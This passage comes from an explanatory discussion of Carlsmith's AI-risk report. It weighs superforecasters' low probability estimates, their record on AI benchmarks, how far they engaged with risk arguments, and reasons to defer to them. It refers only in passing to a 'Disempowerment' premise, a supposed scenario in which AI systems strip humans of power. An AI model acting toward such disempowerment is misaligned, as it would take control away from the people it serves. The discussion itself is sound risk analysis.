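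His doubts about their track record are reasonable. Superforecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, and by late 2026 their 12% for AGI by 2043 looks far too low. But they already gave Timelines 80%, so even certainty about it would raise their six-premise total by only a quarter. Their record on AI progress is also only indirect evidence about Disempowerment, which depends on how well people would recover from a disaster.

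A former employee of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, recalled that many superforecasters knew almost nothing about the arguments for AI risk and had no interest in discussing them. A participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament said that most superforecasters there did not engage with the arguments in any depth. These complaints apply less to Good Judgment's 21 superforecasters, who reviewed a long report that sets out the arguments in detail.

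Carlsmith also saw an argument for deferring to the superforecasters more than he did. People who disagree often know the same considerations but weigh them differently. Good forecasters may weigh them better without being able to explain how, so a reader could find their written reasons unpersuasive and still learn something from their numbers. This is a fair point about the group's low score for Disempowerment if its members weighed the evidence on the assumption that the earlier premises had come true.
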